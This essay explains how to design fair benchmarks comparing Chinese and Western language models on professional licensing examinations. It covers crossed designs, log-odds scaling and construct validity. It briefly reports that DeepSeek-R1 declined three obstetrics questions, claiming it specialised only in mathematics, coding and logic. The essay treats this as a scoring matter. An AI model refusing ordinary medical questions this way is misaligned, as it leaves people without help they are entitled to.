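# Comparing Western and Chinese language models on professional knowledge: how to design a fair benchmark

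## Chinese and Western models and the examinations used to test them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of writing to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Familiar examples are ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name. These programs answer questions about medicine, law and accounting in fluent prose, so researchers want to measure their knowledge of each profession. A convenient method is to give a model the examination that people must pass before they can practise. Many researchers then compare the results by country to see whether Chinese or Western models have better knowledge of a profession.

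In such comparisons, a Chinese model is one whose developer is based in China, and a Western model is one whose developer is based in North America or Europe. The label refers only to the developer's location, not to the training data, so a Chinese model may have been trained on a great deal of English text.

### How a model takes an examination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that different models face the same test. In a multiple-choice examination, each question with its answer options is called an item. The researcher gives the model a prompt, which is input text containing an instruction and an item, and compares the option the model chooses with the official answer key. The model's accuracy is the share of items on which its choice matches the key.

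Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models*, tested these models on the 2021 paper of China's National Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors in China must pass to practise. The examination has 600 items in four sections of 150. Each item has five options, one of them correct, and a candidate needs 360 points to pass. Blind guessing would score about 120. The researchers pasted a standard instruction in Chinese into each model's public chat page, followed by the questions. They entered 431 of the 600 items one at a time and grouped those that shared a patient's case or a list of options. They opened a new chat for each entry so that nothing carried over from earlier questions, and they gave the models no worked examples.

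DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer three questions, all on obstetrics and gynaecology, replying that it specialised in mathematics, coding and logic. Wang and colleagues excluded the three from the calculation, which gave the model 573 correct answers out of 597, or 96%. Counting them as wrong would have given 95.5%. The half-point difference changes nothing in this case, but the way refusals are scored would matter for a model that refuses often, and a reader cannot tell from the percentage alone which method was used.

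### The developers and their models in December 2026

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has dozens of developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (whose models are called Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) are the best known abroad, but Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance (Doubao), Baidu (ERNIE) and Tencent also maintain model families. A study with two or three models from each side therefore covers much more of the American field than of the Chinese one.

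In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far models with public weights trail the others, rather than comparing countries. He used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models with public weights with 337, a score that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Claude Fable 5.2 also holds the record on a separate scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

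A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training that determine its answers. When a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM among the open-weight families. It classes OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude as closed, since users can reach them only through the developer's servers. In the September 2026 edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's main index were closed and the next four were open. The split between open and closed models matches the split between Chinese and Western ones only roughly. Amazon, for example, released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December. Ergo now leads the American open-weight models with 323 on the Progress Index, about three months behind Kimi by Raschka's measure.

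A researcher who downloads a model's weights can repeat the test on exactly the same model years later, but one who uses a public chat page may not be able to, because the developer can replace the model behind it at any time without changing the name.

### From English tests to Chinese licensing examinations

Early benchmarks tested language skills, mostly in English. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) begins with GLUE, a 2018 collection of nine English tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, an early language model, soon outscored people on it. Researchers then built harder collections, and later tests of knowledge. The most influential of these tests was MMLU, a 2020 set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Much of its professional material comes from American sources, including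 practice questions for the bar examination and the medical licensing examination, so "professional law" on MMLU means American law.

Chinese researchers have built counterparts to the English-language benchmarks. CLUE, from 2020, is a rough Chinese equivalent of GLUE, and both test language understanding rather than professional knowledge. C-Eval and CMMLU followed in 2023, with multiple-choice questions in Chinese on subjects from school to professional level. Among the specialist benchmarks, CMExam draws on the medical licensing examination, JEC-QA draws on the national judicial examination, and FinEval covers finance and accounting. The more recent QualBench pools questions from Chinese qualification examinations in several professions. Writing a test in Chinese removes an American bias but may well introduce a Chinese one. Ni and colleagues, who reviewed 283 benchmarks of all kinds,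 count unfairness from cultural and linguistic bias among the field's main faults.

The first licensing studies tested Western models on examinations from several countries. Wang and colleagues cite results from 2024 in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.4% on the American medical licensing examination, 93.3% on a British one, 91.7% on Hong Kong's and 84.9% on mainland China's. Researchers then began comparing Chinese models with Western ones. On the Chinese nursing examination, GPT-4 scored 80.7%, between Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 at 88.9% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot-3.5 at 78.1%. Developers have since replaced these models several times, and the scores are now useful mainly for showing that GPT-4o did noticeably worse on the mainland Chinese medical examination than on the others.

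The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 led to many more such studies. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 371 papers on DeepSeek's medical uses from the first eleven months of 2025, of which 163 came from China. A common design is to test Chinese and Western models on the same Chinese licensing examination. Diao, Wu and colleagues, for instance, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four Chinese models on medical licensing questions from 2018 to 2024. Other teams have used the examinations for pharmacists and for social workers, and some newer rankings grade models on pieces of professional work instead of using examinations.

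### Who uses the comparisons

Hospitals are the most obvious audience. Several large Chinese hospitals already use DeepSeek to follow up patients, analyse images and handle paperwork, according to Zhang and colleagues. Its open weights let a hospital run the model on its own machines, so patient records stay in the building. The research supporting such use is weak and consists mostly of test scores and simulated cases. Zhang and colleagues rated 235 of the 353 original studies they reviewed as low-quality evidence and only 24 as high-quality, and they found no prospective randomised trial that measured patient outcomes.

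Students are another audience for benchmark results. Wang and colleagues advise candidates for the Chinese medical examination to prepare with DeepSeek rather than OpenAI's models. This is a fair use of an examination score, since the students have to pass that examination. Developers use benchmark results to find a model's weak subjects and decide what to improve.

Firms and governments look more at the general gap between the two countries' models. In a joint report of November 2026 on Chinese models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, partly because of their near-frontier performance, cost and freedom to customise. The committee also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how these models behave. Its first recommendation is to build an American alternative.

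Estimates of that general gap vary with the benchmark used. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model about 3% behind the best American one after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), traces the figure to LiveBench, a benchmark of general questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, a gap of 2.3 points, or about 3% of the higher score. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, so the closeness at the top did not extend far down the list. The estimate also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

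In Raschka's December figures, Kimi trails Claude by 31 points out of 368, or about 8%. The gap has not necessarily widened since October, because the two percentages come from different scales. Neither figure directly measures professional knowledge. LiveBench does not test any country's drug law or treatment guidelines, and a model can lead on puzzles while knowing little of what a Chinese pharmacist must know. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese government research academy for information technology, told China Daily that Chinese models are broadly comparable with foreign rivals in basic capabilities and can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks. If he is right, Chinese models could outscore Western ones on a Chinese licensing examination.

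### Two results for one examination

In medicine the ranking does reverse, but published results differ widely on the size of the Chinese lead. In one comparison, on the 2024 National Medical Licensing Examination, DeepSeek-R1 scored 92% and ChatGPT-4o 87.2%, a gap of about 5 points. On the 2021 examination, Wang and colleagues found 96% for DeepSeek-R1 and 75.3% for GPT-4o, a gap of nearly 21 points. DeepSeek-V3, which they also tested, scored 93%, still almost 18 points above GPT-4o. Someone choosing a model would take the smaller gap as a reason to prefer DeepSeek slightly and the larger one as a reason to rule out OpenAI.

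Most of the disagreement between the two comparisons is over the American model, GPT-4o, whose scores differ by 12 points, while DeepSeek-R1's differ by 4. Other results suggest that GPT-4o's low score is the outlier. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 result of 84.9% on this examination, which is close to the other comparison's 87.2% and far from their own 75.3%. DeepSeek's scores are high across studies. *Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China’s National Medical Licensing Examination* (2026), which covers papers from 2004 to 2022 and tests no Western model, has average scores of 91.2% for R1 and 91.1% for V3.

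Wang and colleagues also tested two more OpenAI models built for harder reasoning, o1 pro and o3-mini, which scored 75% and 75.8%, practically the same as GPT-4o. It follows from the published counts that o3-mini also missed 123 of the 150 questions that o1 pro got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared about 36. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were both wrong on just 12. So there is a block of questions that OpenAI's models tended to miss together and that DeepSeek-R1 mostly got right. This pattern could come from a common gap in what OpenAI's models had learned or from something in the test that affected all three alike, and the published counts are not enough to determine which.

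Both comparisons pair DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, but they may have used different versions, which might explain the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues used the chat pages with default settings and give no dated version for any OpenAI model, whereas the DeepSeek-only study identifies its models as R1-0528 and V3-0324. The test dates are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues state that they ran the tests from 3 to 9 February 2025, but their results include Qwen 3, which Alibaba released in April 2025, according to Lambert's timeline. They must have tested at least that model later, on a date they do not report.

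The two comparisons also used different questions, from the 2021 and 2024 exam papers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine why DeepSeek did so much better, because they did not also test the models on an English-language medical examination.

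## What a fair comparison means

The result from Wang and colleagues has two plausible explanations. DeepSeek-R1 may be better at medicine in general, or only at medicine as China teaches and examines it. It would lead on a Chinese exam in either case. An American exam would have helped distinguish the two explanations, because DeepSeek-R1 should lead there only if it is better in general.

### Three questions, three tests

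Scores on a Chinese licensing examination can help readers decide which model to use in China. They cannot settle two other questions that readers use them to answer: whether each group of models is stronger on its own country's practice, and which group is more capable overall.

A hospital in Chengdu that wants an assistant for its doctors should test the models it could install, on Chinese material and in Chinese. It does not need to know why one of them leads. If DeepSeek wins because its developer trained it on the right textbooks, the hospital still benefits. The hospital would learn very little from an American examination. It would also learn very little from an average over all Chinese models, because it will install only one.

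Testing whether each group of models knows its own country's practice better requires both countries' examinations. If a model scores 88% on the Chinese paper and 86% on the American one, it may be slightly stronger on Chinese medicine, or the American paper may be harder. The other group's scores on the same two papers are needed to distinguish these explanations.

To support a claim about overall capability, a benchmark needs material that favours neither group of models, or a mixture in which the biases cancel out. It also needs to cover more than one subject, because even a perfect pair of medical examinations would support a conclusion only about medicine, not about law or accounting.

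### The same test or equal familiarity

In *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, Siam, Varela and colleagues (2025) gave four models the same 376 official sample questions and described this as a matter of fairness. Every model also received any pictures included in the questions. In *OpenMedEval*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) standardized more of the test. They gave 172 open-weight models the same five worked examples and the same instruction, scored them by the same rules, and capped every answer at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

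There is a good case for judging every model by the same standard, wherever it was trained. An examination board gives no extra marks to a candidate who trained abroad, and a doctor's mistake can harm a patient whatever the reason for it. Outsiders can also check whether a researcher applied the same standard to every model.

Identical treatment can still favour one side. A model that reasons at length may hit the 2,048-token cap before it names an option, and Bi and colleagues counted such answers as wrong. They did not record how often this happened to each model. They deliberately made one exception to identical treatment by giving each model the questions in the chat format its developer had used in training, because an unfamiliar format would have lowered its score for reasons unrelated to medicine.

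That exception rests on a different idea of fairness, that candidates should be equally familiar with the material. If two candidates studied different books, the difference in their scores may reflect the books more than their ability. Siam and colleagues write that the public sample questions were almost certainly in the models' training data, and that the weaker scores of xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen could come from narrower training data rather than poorer reasoning. Their study therefore meets the standard of giving every model the same test, but perhaps not that of equal familiarity.

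If a Shanghai doctor and a Boston doctor, equally respected by their colleagues, took each other's licensing exams in perfect translation, each would be tested on material specific to the other's country. Wang and colleagues counted 51 questions related to tuberculosis among the 600 on the 2021 Chinese exam. The disease is about 13 times as common in China as in the United States, so the Boston doctor has probably seen few cases. When experts dispute an answer, the Chinese board follows the textbooks of the People's Medical Publishing House, which she has never read. The Shanghai doctor would lose marks on the American exam over US screening guidelines and consent rules.

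A Shanghai hospital that needs a doctor on Monday should rely on the Chinese exam result and hire the Shanghai doctor. But a research institute looking for the abler doctor needs more than that result, because the exam favoured the Shanghai doctor. If each doctor scored 15 points lower on the other country's exam, the institute would have no reason to prefer either.

The comparison with models is imperfect because most doctors train mainly in one country, whereas a model can be trained on the textbooks of both. Wang and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning often referred to the Chinese textbooks that the board treats as authoritative. OpenAI could have trained on them too, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did. Familiarity with such textbooks is also part of what a developer sells. Adjusting for it would make sense in a study of general capability but would mislead the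 Chengdu hospital.

In that study, DeepSeek-R1 answered 121 more questions correctly than GPT-4o. The test had fewer than half that many tuberculosis questions, so unequal familiarity with the disease cannot explain the whole gap.

### The crossed design

A crossed design gives both groups of models both countries' examinations. Everyone sits the same papers, and each group is at home once. Let D1 be the Chinese models' lead on the Chinese examination and D2 their lead on the Western one, with a minus sign where they trail. Then:

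Overall lead = (D1 + D2) / 2

Home advantage = (D1 − D2) / 2

Some invented scores, in per cent, show how it works:

| | Chinese examination | American examination |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 88 | 86 |
| Western models | 80 | 90 |
| Chinese models' lead | D1 = 8 | D2 = −4 |

The Chinese models' overall lead is (8 − 4) / 2 = 2 points, and the home advantage is (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 points. Using only the Chinese paper would have given a Chinese lead of 8 points, and using only the American paper would have given a Western lead of 4. There can be a home advantage even when one group leads on both papers. With D1 = 12 and D2 = 4, the Chinese models lead on both, by 8 points overall, and the home advantage is still 4 points.

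Suppose the Chinese models have a general lead of L points on any examination, and familiarity adds c points to their score on the Chinese paper and w points to the Western models' score on the American one. The Chinese models' lead is then D1 = L + c on the Chinese paper and D2 = L − w on the American one. The difficulty of each paper cancels because both groups sat it. Half the difference between D1 and D2 is (c + w) / 2, the average of the two bonuses. Half their sum is L + (c − w) / 2, which equals the general lead only if the two bonuses are equal.

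The two home bonuses may well be unequal. The invented scores fit a general Chinese lead of 2 with a bonus of 6 on each side, but they fit equally well if the Western models are 4 points better in general, the Chinese models have a home bonus of 12 and the Western models have none. Something like the second case is quite possible. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese text makes up less than 5% of OpenAI's training data and more than 40% of DeepSeek's, although neither company has published its figure. If both groups were trained extensively on American medical text but only the Chinese models on Chinese medical text, then the Chinese bonus c is large, the Western bonus w is close to zero, and the formula for the overall lead overstates the Chinese models' general capability relative to the Western models'. The crossed design therefore measures home advantage better than it measures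 general capability.

### Why points on two examinations differ

Both formulas combine points from two examinations as if they were the same unit, but a point can represent a different amount of knowledge on each. Questions that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, don't contribute to any lead. The same large difference in knowledge may therefore produce a lead of 2 points on an examination full of very easy questions and 10 points on one of medium difficulty.

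Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, ran into this problem when they compared about 80 models on general questions and on questions about particular cultures. They turned to the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It works with odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and takes their natural logarithm, the log-odds. In the Rasch model,

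log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty of the question.

When two language models answer the same question, subtracting one model's equation from the other's removes the question's difficulty and leaves the difference in ability. Ability differences measured on two sets of questions are then in the same unit, provided the statistical model fits both sets reasonably well.

A proper Rasch analysis needs every model's answer to every question. A reader with only the total scores can approximate one with ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. The invented scores on the Chinese paper become 1.99 and 1.39, so D1 is 0.61 (calculated before rounding). Those on the American paper become 1.82 and 2.20, so D2 is −0.38. The overall lead is 0.11 and the home advantage is 0.49. As in points, the overall lead is modest and the home advantage is larger.

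Near 100%, differences in percentage points and in log-odds diverge. Going from 50% to 52% adds 0.08 to the log-odds, while going from 96% to 98% adds 0.71, because the model now makes half as many errors. In percentage points, two strong models on an easy exam look almost tied even if one makes twice as many errors. Log-odds show this difference, but they also magnify luck. On a test of 100 questions, the step from 96% to 98% is only two questions. A perfect score has no finite log-odds. Statisticians often handle this by adding half a right answer and half a wrong one to each total, but the hundredth correct answer then adds 1.1, nearly twice D1 in the example. Using a harder exam is better than relying on any formula.

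### What real crossed comparisons have found

Siam and colleagues used only an American exam, the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Its three steps cover basic science, clinical knowledge and the independent management of patients. DeepSeek scored 89, 93 and 84% on them, ChatGPT 87, 85 and 80%, Grok 76, 77 and 73%, and Qwen 71, 78 and 72%. DeepSeek's lead over ChatGPT across all the questions was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Two equally good models would show a gap this large by chance about one time in seven.

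DeepSeek at least matched ChatGPT on the American examination, which suggests that its strength is not purely Chinese. However, "ChatGPT" here was GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, which made the comparison easier for DeepSeek. The result also depends heavily on which model represents China. On the three steps, D2 against ChatGPT is 2, 8 and 4 points with DeepSeek, and −16, −7 and −8 with Qwen. The gap between the two Chinese models was larger on every step than the gap between DeepSeek and ChatGPT. The study had no Chinese examination, so it cannot be used to calculate a home advantage for any of these pairs.

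*DentalBench* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on dental questions in Chinese and in English, and the leader changed with the language. On single-answer questions in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.1% and GPT-4o scored 64.9%. In English, DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.0% and GPT-4o scored 74.0%. The formulas give a home advantage of 12.6 points, which is the average of the two leads, and practically no overall lead for either side.

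The two halves of the benchmark are not equivalent, though. The Chinese questions have five options and come from textbooks and the national dental licensing examination of 1999 to 2021. The English questions have four options, so random guessing scores higher, and they come from public collections of medical questions. One of these collections, MedMCQA, consists of Indian medical entrance questions, which hardly favor an American model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch in sources may contribute to the gap between the languages.

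DeepSeek-R1's English score is also odd. R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 7 points in Chinese but scored 8 points below it in English, where it also fell slightly below GPT-4o mini. Replacing R1 with V3 reduces the home advantage to 5.1 points. The advantage appears with either DeepSeek model, but its size is uncertain.

OpenMedEval comes closer to a crossed design, since Bi and colleagues ran the same open-weight models on American and Chinese medical examinations under one protocol. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.0% on the American questions and 75.5% on the Chinese ones, while Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 95.0% and 52.0%. Bi and colleagues treat Llama's 43-point drop as a sign of weakness in Chinese, but DeepSeek-R1 dropped half as much, 21.5 points, on examinations from its own country. A good part of Llama's drop may therefore come from harder examinations. Of the 90 examinations in the Chinese average,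 82 certify specialists and senior physicians, whereas the American questions test candidates for a basic licence.

The table applies the formulas to two pairs from each benchmark. Positive leads favour the Chinese model.

| Pair | D1 (points) | D2 (points) | Overall lead (points) | Home advantage (points) | Overall lead (log-odds) | Home advantage (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental: DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o | 11.2 | −13.9 | −1.4 | 12.6 | −0.05 | 0.59 |
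| Dental: DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 4.4 | −5.7 | −0.6 | 5.1 | −0.04 | 0.24 |
| Medical: DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-405B | 23.5 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Medical: DeepSeek-R1 and Phi4-Reasoning-14B | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.29 | −0.13 |

The choice between points and log-odds hardly matters for the dental pairs, because all the scores lie between 60 and 77%. It matters a great deal for the medical pairs, because all three models scored at least 95% on the American exam. Against Llama, DeepSeek-R1's home advantage is nearly as large as its overall lead in points, but only a third as large in log-odds. Against Phi4-Reasoning, a small model from Microsoft, the home advantage changes sign between the two scales. The benchmark has only 453 English questions in all, so the 2 points between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama on the American exam amount to fewer than ten questions. These results support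 a large DeepSeek lead over Llama on the Chinese exams, but the American scores are too close to 100% to establish how much of that lead is home advantage.

### Why separate studies do not add up to one

One could build a crossed design from published results, though the two comparisons would come from separate studies. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 scored 17.7 points higher than GPT-4o on the Chinese examination. Siam and colleagues found that the same model scored about 4.7 points higher than ChatGPT on the American one, averaged over the three steps. The formulas would then give an overall lead of 11.2 points for DeepSeek-V3 and a home advantage of 6.5 points.

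Neither number means much, because the American model was GPT-4o in one study and GPT-4o mini in the other. In the dental benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 13 points lower than GPT-4o in both languages. If we replace the mini version's score with GPT-4o's 90.4% from 2024, which Wang and colleagues cite, D2 becomes slightly negative, the overall lead falls to 8.0 and the home advantage rises to 9.7. But that score comes from a third study, with its own questions and settings.

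Matching the model names would not be enough either. *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, including one in which GPT-4o scored 88.2% on the 2021 exam in June 2024. The following year, Wang and colleagues tested a model of the same name on the same exam, also through a web page, and it scored only 75.3%. The exam year therefore cannot explain the lower score, though a change of version, prompt or scoring might. *Performance benchmarking of LLMs on Chinese national medical licensing education* (Tang, Chen and Wang, 2026) reported 82.8% on a smaller selection of questions in both languages. Replacing 75.3% with 88.2% cuts D1 by 12.9 points, which moves the overall lead and the home advantage by about 6.5 points each, as much as the entire home advantage in the first calculation.

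Second-hand tables can introduce mistakes. For the 2024 Chinese paper, Zong and colleagues list 92% for GPT-4o and 87.2% for DeepSeek-R1, the reverse of the scores given earlier. One version must be wrong, and until someone checks the original, D1 could be either +4.8 or −4.8 points. Six of the 14 studies in the review give no testing date, so readers often cannot tell which version of a model the researchers used. Zong and colleagues advise treating the scores as descriptions of individual studies, not as comparable measurements.

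More elaborate statistics do not solve this problem. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* is a network meta-analysis, which links separate studies through the models they have in common. This works only if the shared model is the same in each study, or if the analysts can identify and correct for whatever makes its score vary. GPT-4o's scores on a single paper differ by 13 points, which makes that doubtful. The sound procedure is for one team to run both examinations on the same dated model versions, with the same settings and at about the same time.

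### A third country's examination

An examination from a third country might separate a general lead from unequal home bonuses, which a crossed design cannot do. If neither group has a home bonus on that examination, the Chinese models' lead on it, D3, equals the general lead, L. The Chinese models' home bonus is then c = D1 − D3, and the Western models' is w = D3 − D2. In the invented example, D3 = 2 would mean that both bonuses were 6 points, and D3 = −4 would mean that only the Chinese models had one. The leads have to be on a common scale, so log-odds are again safer than points.

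*Generative Artificial Intelligence-driven orthodontic education practices* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 74 anatomy questions from Turkey's dental specialty examination. GPT-4o scored 98.6%. DeepSeek-V3, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet each scored 89.2%, seven questions fewer. Anatomy is about as neutral as a subject can be, because it does not depend on national law. GPT-4o stood out, but the results show no sign of a divide between Chinese and Western models. Other parts of the examination are less neutral. *Comparative performance of ChatGPT, Gemini, and Deepseek on endodontic exam questions* cautions that the root-canal questions are specific to Turkey and reflect its system of dental education.

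Neutral ground has a weakness, because nobody outside the companies knows how much Turkish, Korean or Norwegian material each model was trained on. If one group has seen more of it, D3 measures that difference along with general capability. For example, the Korean licensing questions in KMMLU-Pro are foreign to both groups, but one group may have been trained on more Korean material than the other.

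Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, give an idea of how much this could matter. They tested models on questions from six countries, drawn from sources such as citizenship tests, school examinations and civil service examinations, so the results cover general and cultural knowledge, not professional knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B beat GPT-4o by 3.7 points on the Chinese questions and lost by 1 point on the American ones, 99% to 100%, so the crossed formulas give Qwen an overall lead of 1.3 points. But GPT-4o was well ahead on the other four countries' questions, by 7.6 points on the French, 8.8 on the Thai, 20.8 on the Norwegian and 31.7 on the Korean.

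Part of that spread comes from measuring the lead in percentage points. In log-odds, GPT-4o's lead is between 1.7 and 1.9 for France, Norway and Korea, and 0.4 for Thailand. The three similar leads suggest that GPT-4o was the stronger model on this kind of knowledge, and that the crossed result didn't show this because the American questions were too easy to separate the two. But it is equally possible that OpenAI collected more French, Norwegian and Korean text than Alibaba did. A country's location is also a poor guide to how much text about it a model has seen, since Korea is China's neighbour and Qwen lost by the most points there. Using several third countries at least guards against an unlucky choice, because the Thai questions alone would have shown a fairly close contest and the Korean questions alone a large lead for GPT-4o.

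## When an examination can stand in for professional knowledge

All these calculations treat an examination score as a measure of professional knowledge. This assumption needs its own justification, because nobody can observe a model's knowledge directly. Psychologists call such a quantity a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models and contrasts them with a person's height, which anyone can measure. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a construct. For example, a researcher who wants to know how well a model knows Chinese social work (the construct) can count its correct answers on the Chinese social work examination (the proxy).

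Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports a claim about the quality the test is meant to measure. The American psychologist Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. A high score on an exam about Chinese welfare law may be good evidence that a model knows the law but poor evidence that it could advise a family in distress.

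A test can cover too little of the construct it is meant to measure, which Messick called construct underrepresentation. Its scores can also depend on something other than the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. For example, difficult prose in a test of subject knowledge makes the test too hard for poor readers, and clues in the answer options make it too easy for candidates who notice them.

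Many benchmark developers offer no evidence that their benchmarks are valid. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 38% drew on human examinations or other existing material, and only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its developers claimed.

### The argument from score to knowledge

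A researcher who infers professional knowledge from a model's examination score relies on four premises:

1. The examination samples the knowledge that the profession requires.
2. In people, the score says something about competence.
3. In a language model, the score means the same thing.
4. The score comes from knowledge and not from clues in the answer options.

Licensing examinations leave out much of what professionals do. Michael Kane, research director of the US National Conference of Bar Examiners, explained why in *The Role of Licensure Tests* (The Bar Examiner, 2005). Examiners concentrate on knowledge and skills whose absence would put clients at risk, and on those they can mark consistently. They leave out routine work such as scheduling, and complex performances that markers would judge subjectively. A lawyer may therefore pass with a good knowledge of contract law and still be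 a poor negotiator.

The best reply to this objection is the narrower claim that an examination can reveal a good deal about knowledge of contract law even if it reveals little about negotiation. Examinations also have an advantage over questions gathered from the internet, because examiners can use surveys of new practitioners to decide how much weight to give each subject. MMLU, the general benchmark of 57 subjects, has no such basis for its weights. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that it contains 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. So law counts almost six times as much as chemistry in a simple average over all questions.

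It is hard to show that people with higher examination scores do better work. Where a licence is compulsory, only those who pass may practise, so nobody can observe how those who fail would have done. There is also no good general measure of the quality of a lawyer's or doctor's work. Kane describes a three-year attempt by the US National Board of Medical Examiners to rate medical students at the bedside. When two examiners each watched the same student with a different patient, their ratings agreed no better than chance.

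Examiners therefore usually rely on experts to identify the skills a practitioner must have. Kane calls these skills "necessary, but not sufficient" for effective practice, so a low score is more informative than a high one. He adds that licensing is not meant to rank candidates by the quality of their future service. Researchers who rank a model with 84 points above one with 73 are using the examination for a purpose its designers did not intend. The higher-scoring model may well know more of the tested material, but it would not necessarily do the job better.

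The step from people to models is the most disputed part of the argument. Sühr and colleagues compare it to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may produce a number, although the robot has no pulse. Test designers use a particular human population to choose and calibrate their questions. Using the test on another group requires measurement invariance, which means that people or models with the same level of the construct being measured have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

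Examiners can assume that a person who recites a tax rule can also do the simple multiplication it requires. A model may know the rule but get the multiplication wrong, so its score depends on a skill the examiners did not mean to measure.

Much of the evidence that invariance fails comes from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models agreed with both a statement and its opposite. A general tendency to agree should matter less in professional examinations, where questions have correct answers, so invariance needs to be checked separately for them.

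In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) made such a check in medicine. They matched each question in MedQA, a benchmark of American licensing questions, with ten patient records in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the doctor's assessment and plan. GPT-4 was right on 71% of the examination questions but only 28% of the real cases. Llama 3 scored 54% on the questions and 48% on the cases, so it ranked below GPT-4 on the examination but above it on the records. Across the seven models with published scores, the two rankings are almost uncorrelated.

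GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real records, which explains part of its fall, but the correlation stays weak without GPT-4. The records also offered no answer options and contained a lot of irrelevant detail, and two cases that share a diagnosis may not require the same knowledge. The models are now old, and newer ones may be much better at applying their examination knowledge to patient records. Even so, the licensing examination in this experiment clearly failed to predict which model would do better on related work.

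When a single examination ranks a Chinese model against a Western one, the ranking needs confirmation from a second measure. Comparing two models arguably requires less of an examination than comparing a model with a person, and Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. But they also cite evidence that rankings carry over reliably from one test to another only if the models had the same training data, which is rarely true of a Chinese and a Western model.

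Clues in the answer options are easier to investigate. In an options-only test, the researcher hides the question and asks the model to choose from the options. A score well above chance means the model may not need the question.

### The social work study of 2024

Qi, Perron and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Cultural Context*, gave China's national social work examination to four Chinese and four Western models. The Chinese models were Baidu's ERNIE 4.0, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-2.5 and Moonshot-v1. The Western models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and the French model Mistral Large. Developers have since replaced all eight, so the scores are out of date. The method is still worth copying because the researchers analyzed the models' reasoning and the examination itself as well as the scores.

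Qi and colleagues chose the intermediate level of the examination as a proxy for foundational knowledge of Chinese social work because it covers both law and applied knowledge and is closer to what most practitioners know. There are two other levels. The assistant level has no paper on law and policy. The advanced level consists entirely of scenarios, and candidates for it need five years of work experience after passing the intermediate level.

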